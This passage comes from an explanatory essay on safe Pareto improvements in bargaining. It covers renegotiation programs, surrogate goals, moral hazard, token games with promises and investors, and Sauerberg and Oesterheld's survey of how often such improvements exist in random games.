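Alice may worry that a longer list will leave her with a worse deal. She can avoid this by adding only outcomes that give Bob no more than the larger of what he would have got otherwise and what he gets in the efficient deal he likes least. If they are dividing money, that is the deal where she takes all of it. Bob has little reason to hold out for a fallback that is no better for him than that. If both of them add such outcomes, their lists overlap, and each gets at least as much as in their own least preferred efficient deal.

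How much this guarantee is worth depends on how bad failure would have been:

| | Each side's payoff if bargaining fails | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a meeting slot | 0 | 1 |
| Dividing 100 units, with nothing if the demands clash | 0 | 0 |
| Dividing territory worth 100, with a war that costs each side 50 | −50 | 0 |

The last row comes from *Update for readers*, an online summary of the result. The guarantee rules out outcomes that are worse for everyone than giving in completely, such as mutual destruction, but it doesn't help in the demand game, where failed bargaining leaves Alice and Bob with nothing. In the threat example, the guarantee would limit Bob's loss to 60, which is what he would lose by conceding, whereas a surrogate goal reduced his average loss to 24.

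DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no larger guarantee is possible without further assumptions. If Alice thinks Bob may well accept her favourite outcome, she won't add outcomes he likes better, because he might then hold out for them.

### What the result assumes

Alice has to be certain that Bob's program won't punish hers for accepting a fallback. Arguably, Bob has nothing to gain from such punishment. If Alice's program offers the fallback only to programs that don't respond to it by bargaining harder, Bob's program loses the fallback if it does so.

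But as Lukas Finnveden pointed out, the fallback in the published program doesn't come with that condition, so Bob can make his program more demanding in the renegotiation and still have the fallback if it fails. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but this loophole undermines the reason for believing one of them. *Update for readers* proposes making the offer conditional and calls this repair promising but uncertain.

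Even a conditional offer might not be enough. In a commitment race, Bob may avoid learning the details of Alice's program for fear that she will exploit his knowledge. He might then base his demand on something cruder, such as whether she uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and ask for more from anyone who does.

The proof also assumes that the players choose their programs simultaneously and independently. If Alice could announce her program first, she might use the announcement to influence Bob's choice. If they reason alike, her choice might also be evidence about his. The result therefore requires that this evidence be negligible or that the players ignore it, as causal decision theorists would. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument still holds without simultaneous choice, but considers the question open.

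Finally, each side must be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. Suppose Bob's program demands 60 units and he says it would have demanded 60 from a program that didn't renegotiate. Alice needs to check this, because he may have raised the demand when he saw that failure would do little damage. She can check it by reading his code if she can understand all of it, but probably not if the program is a large neural network. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since she would only have to confirm that his agent has the goal and that he has left the bargaining to it.

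### Will cheaper failure raise demands?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves neither side worse off for any given pair of original strategies, but people may choose those strategies differently if they know that failure will be less harmful. This resembles moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks.

Suppose Bob always accepts an even split of 100 units, and gives way to a demand for 70 three times in four. If he doesn't give way, they fight and each loses 30. Alice expects 0.75 × 70 − 0.25 × 30 = 45 from demanding 70, so she asks for 50 and each gets 50. Now suppose they agree beforehand that a fight will leave each of them with 0 instead of −30. Alice now expects 52.5 from demanding 70, so she demands it. Bob's average falls from 50 to 22.5, although the agreement would have helped him if she had been demanding 70 all along.

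Bob should therefore join only if joining doesn't lead Alice to ask for more. DiGiovanni describes two ways to make this condition precise. Participation independence means that Alice's demand is the same as it would have been if Bob hadn't joined. Foreknowledge independence means that her demand is the same as it would have been if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't join.

Suppose Alice writes a program that demands 70 whether or not Bob's program joins. This satisfies participation independence, and Bob does better by joining because he faces the same demand either way. But if Alice chose 70 only because she expected Bob to join, she violates foreknowledge independence, which would have required her to demand 50.

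In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough to give each side a reason to join. DiGiovanni thinks the case for also requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, but describes one advantage. If Alice keeps to the demand she would have made without a safety net, she won't cause extra fights with people who turn out not to use one. In the example, if Bob doesn't join after all, her demand of 70 leads to a real fight a quarter of the time.

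I think Bob has good reason to want the stronger condition, since his loss in the example comes entirely from what Alice expected. But that condition will be harder to check. He can read her program to see how it responds to programs that don't join, but that won't tell him what she would have written if she had expected something else.

It may help if Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal before it settles on any demands. The agent then already cares about the harmless threat when it chooses its demands, so it has no reason to take extra risks. If Bob instead chooses the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect him later, he is tempted to ask for more. Oesterheld sees the same problem in a person who plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in twenty years and lets that plan change many other decisions in the meantime.

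An early decision can also rule out surrogate goals by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, developers strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then cut the system off from all humans, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for this case. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would hinder safe Pareto improvements.

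### Promises that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals both require one side to see how the other decides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for improvements that need only promises about actions, which an observer can check after the game. Courts or the players' reputations can enforce such promises, and people can make them without letting others inspect how they decide.

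One method uses a token game. The players first promise what they will do after each possible result, then announce moves that have no effect in themselves. Suppose two countries dispute a newly ice-free sea route, and each can claim the unowned part with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. They write their token moves on paper and reveal them at the same time.

| Token moves | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs after the token game |
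|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| The first announces, the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v in the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2, so the two games have the same structure and the countries should play them in the same way. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4.) The improvement comes from options that neither country would normally use, such as claiming the other's waters in addition to its own. For example, when the first country wins the token game, a lottery gives it a two-thirds chance of an outcome worth 8 to it and −1 to its rival, and a one-third chance of the reverse. On average, the first country gets 5 and its rival gets 2. The countries couldn't simply agree on one outcome if each expected to get close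 to 5, because no outcome is worth more than 7 in total.

If both token moves are "navy", the countries still go to war half the time and otherwise settle for the outcome worth 2 to each. They have to keep that part of the promise, or the token game would no longer resemble the original.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add an outside investor. Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken, where each gets −9 if both drive straight and every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They promise to play a token game instead and never crash. If both choose "straight" in the token game, they take a safe outcome worth 6 in total and together pay 24 to whoever holds a certificate, so each still ends up with −9. They sell the certificate to an investor in advance and share the price. If the investor expects each driver to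 choose "straight" one time in six, the certificate is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67.

This scheme also avoids the moral hazard in Alice's safety net, because a clash harms the drivers as much as it did before. They gain the same sum no matter how they play. But they must sell the certificate before making any other commitments, or they could raise its price by making a clash more likely. The investor must also have no way to influence them.

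### Which improvement?

Two sides may both want an improvement but disagree about which one. If Aliceland has a 70% chance of winning a war, it may accept only a lottery that gives it the same chance, while Bobbesia insists on even odds. Both countries may prefer either lottery to a war, but if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Renegotiation programs solve part of this problem by guaranteeing the two sides a minimum that they don't have to negotiate.

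Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often the problem arises by searching 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, for safe Pareto improvements. They ranked the improvements by each player's average gain, treating every remaining outcome of the original game as equally likely.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Only one player can gain | Both prefer the same one | They prefer different ones |
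|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Give delegates different goals | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Giving delegates different goals, as in the desert example, works in few games, but where it does work, the players rarely have anything to argue about. Payments between the players make improvements far more common, though most of the added improvements help one player and leave the other no worse off. Payments also give the players something new to divide. When both can gain from a token game with payments, they want different versions of it more than 60% of the time.

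Random games may not resemble real negotiations. The researchers also assumed that each player knows what every improvement is worth to the other, but in practice that depends on how the other player expects the original game to go. Alice has a reason to claim that she expected Bob to give way, because that makes an improvement look less valuable to her and strengthens her case for the version she prefers.
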